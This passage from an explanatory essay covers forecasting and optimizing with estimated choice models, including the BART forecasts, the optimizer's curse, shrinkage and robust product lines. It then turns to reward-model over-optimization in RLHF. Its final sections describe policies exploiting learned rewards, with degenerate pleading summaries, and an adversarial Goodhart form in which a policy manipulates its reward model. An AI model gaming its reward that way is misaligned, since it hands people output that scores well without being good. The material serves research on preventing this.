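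Train also found a mistake in the data. The planners had computer simulations of the transit network for 1965 and 1980. To describe 1975, they took the 1980 network and deleted bus lines that didn't exist yet, but they didn't increase the walking times, even though people have to walk further to a stop when there are fewer lines. Average walking time to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART sample as in the post-BART sample, though bus service had hardly changed. At Train's estimated weight, leaving out 10 minutes of walking would double the predicted odds of taking the bus. The forecast could therefore be wrong even if the estimated tastes were right, because the alternatives were described incorrectly.

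This mistake can explain why Train predicted too many bus riders, but not his error in predicting how many people would walk to BART. Planners knew where the stations would be and calculated those walking times fairly accurately. Train attributed the BART error to unmeasured attributes and most of the remaining error to the walking times, but he called this conclusion tentative until he could repeat the test with hand-calculated data.

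### Two accounts of one forecast

The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that the gap between McFadden's 6.3 percent and Train's 12.3 percent is not due to a difference in models. To see how well the logit predicted choices among alternatives that resembled familiar ones, Train dropped the four people who had walked to BART and deleted that alternative from everyone else's choices. Combining his two bus rows and his two remaining BART rows gives predicted shares of 55.8 percent for driving alone (the actual share was 59.9), 22.9 for sharing a car (21.7), 14.9 for the bus (12.2) and 6.3 for BART (6.2).

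McFadden's article has a table of predicted and actual shares for the same four categories, and all eight numbers match these exactly. Neither work states the connection, so the match is the only evidence for it, but eight numbers are unlikely to match by accident. The celebrated forecast therefore appears to be the one that Train obtained after removing the alternative on which the model had failed. McFadden's article presents 6.3 percent as the team's forecast and doesn't mention the removal, although nobody could have known before the opening which alternative to remove.

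This also explains McFadden's remark about wrong reasons. If walking to BART isn't an available option, the forecast can't overestimate how many people will do it, so his explanation fits the full set of predictions but not the table he printed. He and Train differ on the diagnosis, because Train's tests found no significant difference between walking to BART and walking to a bus. The disagreement is hard to settle because the sample included only four walkers.

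The pre-BART logit's success was narrower than is usually claimed, but still useful. Given that almost nobody walked to BART, the model predicted the share who would drive to it very well, at 5.3 percent against an actual 5.2 percent. Driving to a station was much like driving to a bus stop, which commuters could already do. Even the model's full prediction of 12.3 percent was closer to the actual share than the official forecast of 15 percent, although that comparison is rough because the official figure covered all work trips in the region.

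### Using old tastes in a later year

A forecast for 2040 is an extrapolation even if every bus keeps its present fare and timetable. All the choices in a single survey are made at about the same time, so the data can't show the effect of anything that changes over the years. In *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014) point out that transport planners routinely forecast 20 years or more ahead while assuming that tastes stay constant.

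Researchers can test the assumption where they have surveys of the same area from two dates. They fit a model to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later choices. One measure, the transfer index, compares it with a model fitted directly to the later choices:

TI = [L(old weights) − L(reference)] / [L(new weights) − L(reference)]

Each L is a log-likelihood on the later data, the log of the probability that a model assigned to the choices people made. The reference is a very simple model, typically one that only reproduces market shares. If the log-likelihoods were −1,000 for the reference, −800 for the new weights and −840 for the old ones, the index would be 0.8, meaning that the old weights achieved 80 percent of the improvement over the reference that refitting did.

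The evidence from such tests is mildly encouraging but rather limited. Fox and colleagues reviewed six studies that tested statistically whether weights carry over, and in four of them the researchers concluded that the weights did. Four studies of predictive accuracy had mixed results, and the poor result came from Train's work on BART. Most of the evidence covers ten years or less, and more than half of the studies date from the 1970s and 1980s.

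They then ran their own test using surveys of commuting in the Toronto and Hamilton area from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. Transferability generally declined as the gap between surveys grew, and better-specified models transferred better. The weights on cost transferred less well than those on service, such as travel time, so a forecast of the response to a new toll is less reliable than a forecast of the response to a faster train. The transferred models also overpredicted the shift from local transit to driving between 1986 and 1996, and they underpredicted how much longer commutes would become.

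Fox and colleagues also worry that the model that best explains present behavior may not forecast best, because the analyst may have fitted it too closely to one year's data. The analyst can't detect this from how well the model fits that year.

### Willingness to pay above the prices shown

Researchers can also extrapolate without intending to when they add up estimates of willingness to pay. Suppose a survey about a lake offers improvements in water quality, wildlife and access at yearly costs of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Respondents' estimated willingness to pay for the best level of each improvement is $60, $50 and $40 a year, respectively. Each estimate is within the range of costs in the survey, but the total is $150 a year, and no respondent was shown a cost above $100.

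Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the face validity of choice experiments*, turned this observation into a check. They take the bundle of attribute levels with the highest estimated utility and add up the average willingness to pay for its parts. They then compare the sum with a threshold, usually the highest cost level minus the lowest cost level above zero. For the lake, the threshold is $90, and the estimate exceeds it by 67 percent. They use the difference rather than the highest level because it is the range over which the analyst measured how much people dislike paying. Accepting an estimate above the threshold means assuming that a dollar matters as much outside that range as within it.

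They drew a random sample of articles on food, farming and the environment from 2000 to 2018 and extracted 304 observations, each from a separate sample of respondents. The estimate exceeded the threshold in 65 percent of them. In half of those cases, the estimated value of the best bundle was about twice the threshold or more. In ten observations, the estimate was at least ten times the threshold. The problem was slightly more common for private goods (73 percent) than for public ones (62 percent), and they found no significant improvement over time.

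These figures don't measure how often the studies were wrong. Glenk and colleagues say that true average willingness to pay may be higher than the threshold, since only income limits what a person could pay. But they find some results implausible. In their example, a study whose highest price for a pound of chicken is $10 finds that the average person would pay $30 for an organic, high-welfare version, which perhaps only a few buyers would do.

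Most of the suspected causes make people look less sensitive to cost than they are. Willingness to pay is an attribute's weight divided by the size of the cost coefficient, so even a slightly smaller coefficient inflates every estimate. If an attribute has a weight of 0.6 and the cost coefficient is −0.02 per dollar, the attribute is worth $30. If some respondents ignore the price, perhaps because they will never have to pay it, and the coefficient shrinks to −0.015, the estimate rises to $40. Respondents may also agree to costly options to seem like responsible citizens.

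The choice of prices can cause similar errors. When the highest price is too low, many people still accept it, and the analyst can't tell where demand would run out. When the lowest price is well above zero and people react most strongly to the first few dollars, the model's constant absorbs that initial reluctance, and the cost coefficient reflects only the milder reaction to further increases. Leaving out interactions between attributes can also inflate the estimated total value, because someone who values clean water and wildlife separately may value the two together at less than the sum of their separate values.

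Glenk and colleagues found that studies with a wider relative spread of prices exceeded the threshold less often, while studies that offered more alternatives per question exceeded it more often. Neither the type of choice model nor scripts warning respondents against overstating what they would pay made a significant difference. Glenk and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because the studies differed in too many ways to isolate causes.

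Some colleagues objected that the best bundle may never have appeared in the survey, so nobody should expect a sensible value for it. Glenk and colleagues reply that this objection would undermine the usual practice of showing respondents a fraction of the combinations and estimating the rest. If people have stable preferences and the model is right, it shouldn't matter whether they saw a particular bundle. An implausible total is then a reason to find out which assumption failed. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the check also uses the bundle that the estimates rank highest, and selecting a bundle that way introduces another bias.

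### Evidence about something new

For an alternative within the range of the data, an economist can report a prediction and its standard error. Beyond the range of a studied attribute, she can fit several curves that agree on the data and report how much their predictions differ. In the small bus example, a straight line and a curve that flattens at 20 minutes would predict 78 and 68 percent for the 10-minute bus, respectively. That range represents the uncertainty much better than the 72 to 83 percent from the standard error.

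When an alternative has an attribute that nobody has faced, a model fitted to old choices can only predict what share the alternative would get if it differed from a familiar one in its measured attributes alone. Train's forecast for BART depended on this assumption, and he had to refit the model after BART opened to find out that it didn't hold.

McFadden's preferred remedy is to ask people beforehand what they would choose. He writes that economists have since learned to ask many more questions about well-structured hypothetical choices, and that this gives much better forecasts of demand for innovative products. A survey can vary an attribute that doesn't exist yet, so the analyst can estimate its weight.

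But the studies that Glenk and colleagues examined were surveys of this sort, and two-thirds of them produced a total above the threshold. Researchers should test the prices on a pilot sample. If more than 10 or 15 percent of respondents still accept the highest price, and acceptance is still falling, they should raise it. If fewer than 5 percent accept it and acceptance has leveled off, they should lower it, because prices far into the tail can inflate the estimates again. They should also avoid a lowest price that is already a considerable expense, such as $50 when the highest is $200.

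Where people have made real choices among similar alternatives, economists often fit one model to both those choices and the survey answers. The survey provides the weight on the new attribute, and the real choices constrain the weight on cost and the overall level of demand. The two sources need separate values of μ because survey answers and real choices contain different amounts of noise. Economists still have to guess the constant for the new alternative until it opens.

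## Choosing the best alternative by an estimated model

Economists also use fitted models to optimize decisions, such as how to set fares, design product lines and choose who should receive job training, so optimization doesn't distinguish them from AI developers. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of *Management Science* and identified 55 papers whose authors had estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Most of the models were simple, such as linear or logit regressions.

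The objection is fair, but optimization causes problems for economists too. They have worked out how large some of these problems are and when a choice made with an estimated model comes with a guarantee.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a planner estimates the net benefit of n bus services and builds the one with the highest estimate. Let vᵢ be the true value of service i and v̂ᵢ its estimate, and assume that every estimate is unbiased, so that E[v̂ᵢ] = vᵢ. Write w for the winner and b for the service that is really best. In every sample the winner's estimate is at least as high as b's, and b is worth at least as much as the winner. Therefore

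E[v̂_w] ≥ E[v̂_b] = v_b ≥ E[v_w]

The alternative with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, unless the errors never affect the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same bias for data-driven optimization more generally. Here the inequality means that the expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values.

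The effect is easiest to calculate when every service is worth exactly 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The winner's estimate is then the largest of n random draws, and its average is

E[v̂_w] = s · ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This comes to 0.85s for 3 services, 1.54s for 10, 2.51s for 100 and 3.24s for 1,000. It never exceeds s√(2 ln n), so it grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. The usual 95 percent interval is also useless for the winner. With 100 worthless services, it contains the winner's true value only 8 percent of the time.

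A fitted taste model's errors in valuing different alternatives aren't independent, because the alternatives share the same few weights. Suppose a product has ten yes-or-no attributes, coded +1 and −1, and none of them matters to anyone. If the ten estimated weights have independent normal errors of equal size, the best-looking design combines the level of each attribute with the higher estimate. On average, that design's estimated value is too high by 2.5 standard errors (0.80 × √10), compared with about 3.2 if the 1,024 possible designs had unrelated errors. Sharing weights therefore reduces the overestimate, but with 100 such attributes it would still be 8 standard errors.

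The curse is weaker when the alternatives' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives whose true values were a fixed gap apart. The table gives the gap and the expected disappointment (the chosen alternative's estimated value minus its true value) in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
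|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader noticed an error. The original article gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2, so the curse shrinks much more slowly as the gap grows than they first reported.

Disappointment differs from regret, which is the true value lost by not choosing the best alternative. When the gap is 0, all three alternatives are equally good, so regret is zero even though disappointment is at its highest. A planner would then promise too much without making a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways of correcting the winner's estimate and finds that none is best everywhere. Cross-fitting, which uses different parts of the data to choose and to evaluate, does best when the alternatives are similar,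 while resampling methods often have low error when the differences are moderate.

Regret can be large when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the existing bus service is worth 1, and the planner knows this exactly. She also considers 20 untried services, each worth 0, and estimates their values with a standard error of 1. In 97 percent of samples, at least one untried service will have an estimate above 1, and she will replace a good service with a worthless one. Since standard errors usually grow with distance from the data, choosing the highest estimate tends to favor the alternatives she knows least about.

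### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The expected true value of an alternative, given its estimate, is then

E[vᵢ | v̂ᵢ] = m + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] · (v̂ᵢ − m)

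The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. If σ equals s, the planner should believe half of any estimated advantage over the average. In the example of the untried services, the highest of the 20 estimates is 1.87 on average. If she thought the true values of such services were centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, she would shrink 1.87 to 0.93 and keep the existing service.

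The adjusted value is correct on average for every possible estimate, so it is also correct on average for the highest one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for A/B tests, the randomized experiments that companies use to compare versions of a product. If the true effects are normally distributed and the prior is correct, shrinkage removes the selection bias however strictly the company selects. But a correct prior is hard to obtain. With hundreds of alternatives, the analyst can estimate σ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the estimates, but with only five, that estimate is unreliable.

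Shrinkage lowers a high estimate, but in the formula the expected value still rises linearly with the estimate. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the alternative with the highest estimate therefore also has the highest expected value. Searching a larger set raises the expected value of the chosen alternative, as the table shows for m = 0 and σ = s = 1.

| Number of alternatives | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true value |
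|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A larger search leads to more disappointment, but it also increases the true value of the chosen alternative. The optimizer's curse alone therefore can't explain overoptimization, in which pushing the estimate higher lowers the true value.

True values don't have to be normal for this to hold. Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* discusses for genetic studies, gives the expected true value for any distribution of true values as long as the errors are normal. With error variance s² it is

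E[v | v̂] = v̂ + s² · (d/dv̂) ln p(v̂)

where p is the density of the estimates across all alternatives. The slope of this function equals the variance of v given v̂, divided by s². A variance can't be negative, so a higher estimate never implies a lower expected value.

But the result fails if a few errors are much larger than the rest and the analyst can't tell which. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 99 percent of alternatives and 10 for the other 1 percent. An alternative with an estimate of 3 is worth 1.48 on average, but one with an estimate of 6 is worth only 0.34, because an estimate that high usually comes from one of the large errors. Searching until an estimate reaches 6 would therefore give a worse result on average than stopping at 3.

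### A bound on regret

Economists can also bound regret without a prior. Let δ be the largest error, in either direction, that the model makes anywhere in the set of candidates:

δ = maxₐ |v̂(a) − v(a)|

Let â be the candidate with the highest estimate and a\* the one with the highest true value. The regret from choosing â can be split into three parts:

v(a\*) − v(â) = [v(a\*) − v̂(a\*)] + [v̂(a\*) − v̂(â)] + [v̂(â) − v(â)]

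The middle bracket can't be positive, because â has the highest estimate. Each of the other brackets is the error for a single candidate, so it is at most δ. It follows that

regret ≤ 2δ

No smaller multiple of δ bounds the loss in general. If one service is worth $10 and another $8, errors of just over a dollar in opposite directions can make the worse one look better, so the planner chooses it and loses $2.

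The bound is useful for a short list. Suppose the planner has ten services, and her estimate of the benefit per commuter has a standard error of 5 cents for each, with no other source of error. With at least 95 percent probability, all ten estimates are within 14 cents of the truth, so if she builds the service with the highest estimate, she loses at most 28 cents per commuter compared with building the best one. With 1,000 services, the maximum loss is 41 cents. Four times as many respondents would halve either maximum.

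But δ also includes errors in the assumed shape of the model, which extra respondents don't reduce. Because δ is the largest error in the set, a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still have a large δ. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which an outcome rises in proportion to the dose of a treatment until it peaks, then falls to zero at the full dose. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 99 percent of the full dose, the line explains about 96 percent of the variation in outcomes. However, the line is highest at the full dose, where it predicts 99.5 percent of the best possible outcome and the true outcome is zero.

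With an unlimited set of candidates, the bound on regret may be infinite. If a planner's model is linear in buses per hour, its estimate keeps rising as she adds buses, while the true benefit to commuters levels off. The error then has no upper limit, so the bound puts no limit on her regret.

### Product lines for the worst case

A firm designing a range of products must choose from a finite set of candidates that is too large to test one by one. Marketing researchers usually collect conjoint data through surveys that ask people to rate or choose among product profiles. They then fit a taste model to the data and look for the range with the highest predicted revenue.

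Bertsimas and Mišić (2016), in *Robust Product Line Design*, examined how badly this can go wrong. They used a survey in which 330 people each compared 16 pairs of hypothetical laptop bags. The bags varied in price, from $70 to $100, and in nine yes-or-no features such as a handle or a mesh pocket, giving 3,584 possible bags. A hypothetical firm had to choose five of them to offer against three competing bags. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five, so Bertsimas and Mišić used a search that swaps one bag at a time until no swap raises expected revenue. Such a search usually finds a very good product line, but not necessarily the best.

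They fitted latent class logits, a mixed logit and a first-choice model, in which each customer always buys the bag with the highest utility. For each fitted model m they found a nominal line, meaning the set S of five bags with the highest expected revenue R(S; m). They then assembled an uncertainty set ℳ of models that might be true instead, and found the robust line, which solves

maximize over S: min over m̃ in ℳ of R(S; m̃)

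In one experiment, ℳ contained 100 latent class models, each fitted to a new sample of 330 people drawn with replacement from the original respondents. The table shows expected revenue per customer.

| Number of segments | Nominal line, fitted model | Nominal line, worst model in ℳ | Robust line, worst model in ℳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67.97 | $64.15 | $64.49 |
| 3 | $65.34 | $58.06 | $60.49 |
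| 8 | $67.02 | $51.60 | $58.15 |
| 10 | $65.49 | $50.62 | $57.62 |

With eight segments, the nominal line would earn 23 percent less under the worst model than expected. With ten, the robust line would earn 14 percent more than the nominal line in the worst case. With one segment, robust design makes hardly any difference. A model with more segments has more weights to estimate from the same answers, so the refitted versions differ more. In a similar test of the mixed logit, Bertsimas and Mišić formed ℳ from 100 draws of its estimated parameters, and the nominal lines lost 9 to 11 percent in the worst case.

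The losses were larger when the kind of model was uncertain. A product line designed for a latent class model with three segments would earn $65.34 per customer if that model were right, but $40.98 if customers followed the first-choice model, a loss of 37 percent. A robust line designed for those two models and a 12-segment model would earn between $63.38 and $63.69 under each of the three models.

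In exchange for that protection, the robust line earns less revenue if the firm's preferred model is right. Compared with the line designed for the true model, it would earn about 3 percent less if the three-segment model were true, 4 percent less under the 12-segment model and 13 percent less under the first-choice model. The firm can compromise by maximizing a weighted average of nominal and worst-case revenue. In the eight-segment case, Bertsimas and Mišić found lines that earned almost as much as the nominal line under the fitted model and considerably more in the worst case.

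The 23 percent measures how vulnerable the nominal line is and should not be read as a forecast. Nobody sold any bags in the study, and the worst of 100 models is a harsh standard. Bertsimas and Mišić cite an earlier experiment on the same design problem in which errors in the measured tastes made revenue 2 to 5 percent lower than anticipated. But every model in ℳ came from the same 330 people's answers to questions about the same ten attributes. If buyers also care about something the survey left out, such as how long the bag lasts, the true loss could be larger than the worst case in ℳ.

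### Choosing from a restricted class of policies

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, decide who should get a treatment without fitting a model of the outcome. They apply their method to data from an experiment on job training. Person i in the experiment has characteristics Xᵢ, such as age and schooling. Dᵢ is 1 if the person received training and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is the outcome, such as later earnings. The experimenters know the probability e(Xᵢ) that a person with characteristics Xᵢ received training.

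A policy G is a set of characteristics that would entitle a person to training. Its estimated welfare is

Wₙ(G) = average over i of: YᵢDᵢ / e(Xᵢ) if Xᵢ is in G, and Yᵢ(1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) if not

Only people whose treatment matches what the policy would have given them contribute to this average, and dividing by a probability scales them up to represent everyone else. If half the people received training at random, each match counts double. The estimate is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, whatever the true relation between earnings and characteristics. Empirical welfare maximization means choosing the policy with the highest Wₙ(G) from a class the government specified beforehand.

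The chosen policy's own estimate still suffers from the optimizer's curse, but its regret has a limit. Kitagawa and Tetenov start from the same inequality as above, with the largest error now taken over all the policies in the class, and show that

expected regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(d/n)

Here n is the number of people in the experiment, M is the width of the range of possible outcomes, κ is the lowest probability with which anyone received either treatment, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The VC dimension of the policy class, d, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest group of people that the policies can split into treated and untreated in every possible way. The class of policies that offer training to anyone whose weighted sum of age and schooling passes a threshold has a VC dimension of 3, even though it contains infinitely many policies.

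Quadrupling the number of people therefore halves the bound, and doubling the VC dimension of the class requires twice as many people to keep the same bound. Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no method of choosing a policy from data can improve on the rate √(d/n) in the worst case. Regret can fall faster, at a rate approaching 1/n, if the class contains the best of all possible policies and almost nobody's expected gain from treatment is close to zero.

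The guarantee requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment didn't depend on how much they stood to gain from it. Everyone must have had some chance of each treatment, outcomes must be bounded, and the people the policy will apply to must resemble those in the experiment. If only the mix of characteristics differs, the analyst can correct for it by reweighting. When she has to estimate the treatment probabilities, as she usually does without an experiment, the rate also depends on how well she estimates them.

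The restriction on the class is essential. *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) cites a result by Stoye that worst-case regret doesn't decrease with the sample size if a characteristic is continuous and the policy may depend on it in any way. But the guarantee compares the chosen policy only with the best one in the class, so a government that considers only age thresholds may get close to the best age threshold and still miss a much better rule based on schooling.

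An analyst could instead fit a linear regression of earnings and train everyone with a positive predicted gain. Her policy would come from the same kind of class, defined by a threshold on a weighted sum. But if the regression has the wrong functional form, her policy may never approach the best in the class, however much data she collects. The empirical welfare policy always approaches the best in its class as data accumulate, because Kitagawa and Tetenov maximize an unbiased estimate of welfare, whereas the regression minimizes errors in predicted earnings.

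### Which optimized choices economists can certify

Researchers often claim more than these results support. Of the 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues identified, 53 used a fitted model to calculate how much the optimized decision would gain, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the decision. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals accounted for the decision having been chosen by optimization.

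To see how misleading such calculations can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to American cities. Two published studies had estimated that choosing cities with a fitted model would raise refugees' employment by 22 to 75 percent. The simulation closely matched the setting of one of them, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still gave an estimated gain of about 60 percent. This doesn't prove that the real gains are zero, and Bastani and colleagues mention that one of the two teams has begun estimating them without a model, with promising preliminary results.

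Using one model to choose the policy and another, fitted to separate data, to evaluate it may not solve the problem, as another example from Bastani and colleagues shows. Suppose education raises earnings equally in cities A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data then can't show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that keeps estimated weights small, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. If one standard deviation of education raises earnings by $1,000 in both cities, the model estimates $1,000 in B and $500 in A. It therefore predicts that sending the better-educated half to B and the rest to A would gain about $200 per person over sending everyone to B, when the true gain is zero. A second model fitted to separate data has the same error, so it also predicts the $200 gain.

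Economists can certify a choice from a short list when they have valid error limits for every item on it, and a choice from a restricted class of policies when the data meet Kitagawa and Tetenov's conditions. They can certify a robust design only if they assume that the true model belongs to the uncertainty set. For a choice found by a wider search, they need outcome data that the search did not use. For example, a planner can run the bus service selected by the search alongside the existing one and measure the difference. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid again, because she fixed the comparison before seeing the results.

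She can sometimes avoid a new trial by setting aside part of an earlier randomized experiment and weighting the matching records, as Kitagawa and Tetenov do. But matches become scarce as the number of alternatives grows. If an experiment assigned 6,400 commuters at random to 64 services, only about 100 of them would have used the service that the policy recommends. If the alternatives were pages of generated text, there would usually be no match.

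## What happens when a policy maximizes a learned reward

To find out whether optimizing a learned reward helped, researchers have to evaluate the text the optimized policy writes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people do this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

### People judging optimized summaries

The policies summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Hired labelers read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. Stiennon and colleagues fitted reward models to these choices and trained policies against them with a KL penalty. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

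Moderate optimization worked well. Labelers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the posters' own summaries in 61 percent of comparisons. For a model ten times as large trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize policies against a reward model. They took an earlier reward model, fitted to about 47,000 comparisons, and trained policies against it with penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked summaries less as the scores rose.

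The team's final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their reference policies, while the most heavily optimized policy was about 250 nats away. Over 48 tokens, that is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token in its summaries was about 180 times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy. The over-optimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The team printed eight such summaries, on subjects from a broken fridge to old scars, and all eight contain "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought wise" and a plea with the word "pls".

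Another test by Stiennon and colleagues may help explain the pleas. They took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about 66 percent of the time. They don't connect this result with the pleas, and the policy had trained against an earlier reward model, so the link is only a guess. Such an error does little harm when a reward model compares two ordinary summaries, but a policy that maximizes the score can add a plea to every summary it writes.

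The labelers had also compared very few summaries from optimized policies. None of the policies that contributed to the 47,000 comparisons was more than 3.2 nats from its own reference policy.

A learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, a commonly used formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. When the team sampled up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model. ROUGE scores matched labelers' judgments about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback.

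Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score no longer matches what people want.

### Measuring the whole curve

Collecting enough human judgments to plot quality at many levels of optimization is too expensive for most researchers, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They then generated pairs of responses, labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward.

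The researchers made 100,000 comparisons, set 10 percent aside for testing, and fitted proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, answered a wide range of instructions. They optimized it against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

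Two formulas describe the gold reward R, measured from the reference policy's average in standard deviations of the gold score. With d = √KL,

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curves and are unrelated to the weights of a taste model. Roughly, α describes how much gold reward the policy gains as it starts to change, and β describes how fast that gain shrinks. The square root is convenient because, for small changes in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

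Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, which would prove little because they found the formulas by trying several. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

### Where the gold reward peaks

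For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero gives

d\* = α / (2β), KL\* = α² / (4β²), R\* = α² / (4β)

The whole gain disappears at d = α/β, which is four times as far as the peak when measured in nats.

With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The table shows the gold reward at several values of n.

| Responses drawn, n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
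|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

In this example, a developer who drew 60,000 responses for each prompt would do about as well as one who drew four. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer who drew 1,000 responses instead of 150 would do only slightly worse.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, and the peak is at

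d\* = exp(α/β − 1), R\* = β · d\*

The gain in gold reward disappears at e times the d where it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold reward began to fall. With the number of comparisons held constant, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size. When α is fixed, the location of the peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a modest reduction in β can move the peak much further out. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55.

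More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times didn't change it.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits a proxy's flaws sooner, though they compared only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

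In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. Lambert says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, but he cites no experiment for this. A developer would have to test it on the system in question.

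KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step and moves much further in KL divergence for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold rewards were much closer than at equal KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average score, people rated summaries from the two methods about equally, although the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from the reference policy.

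### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four forms of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Answer length can illustrate each form.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the true reward plus noise. For example, if a few long answers in the sample won their comparisons by luck, the proxy scores similar answers too highly. Selecting answers with high scores then leads to the optimizer's curse. If the noise is well behaved, the shrinkage formula applies, and the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

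The extremal form occurs when optimization takes the policy outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward length without limit, even though extra words eventually stop helping. An economist makes the same mistake when she extends a straight line beyond her data to a 10-minute bus. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments they saw optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

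In the causal form, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect the causal form to look much like the regressional form in their data.

In the adversarial form, the policy would manipulate the proxy, for example by padding its answers because it has inferred that the reward model scores longer answers higher. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. They warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable models, so extrapolating the curves to today's models is risky.

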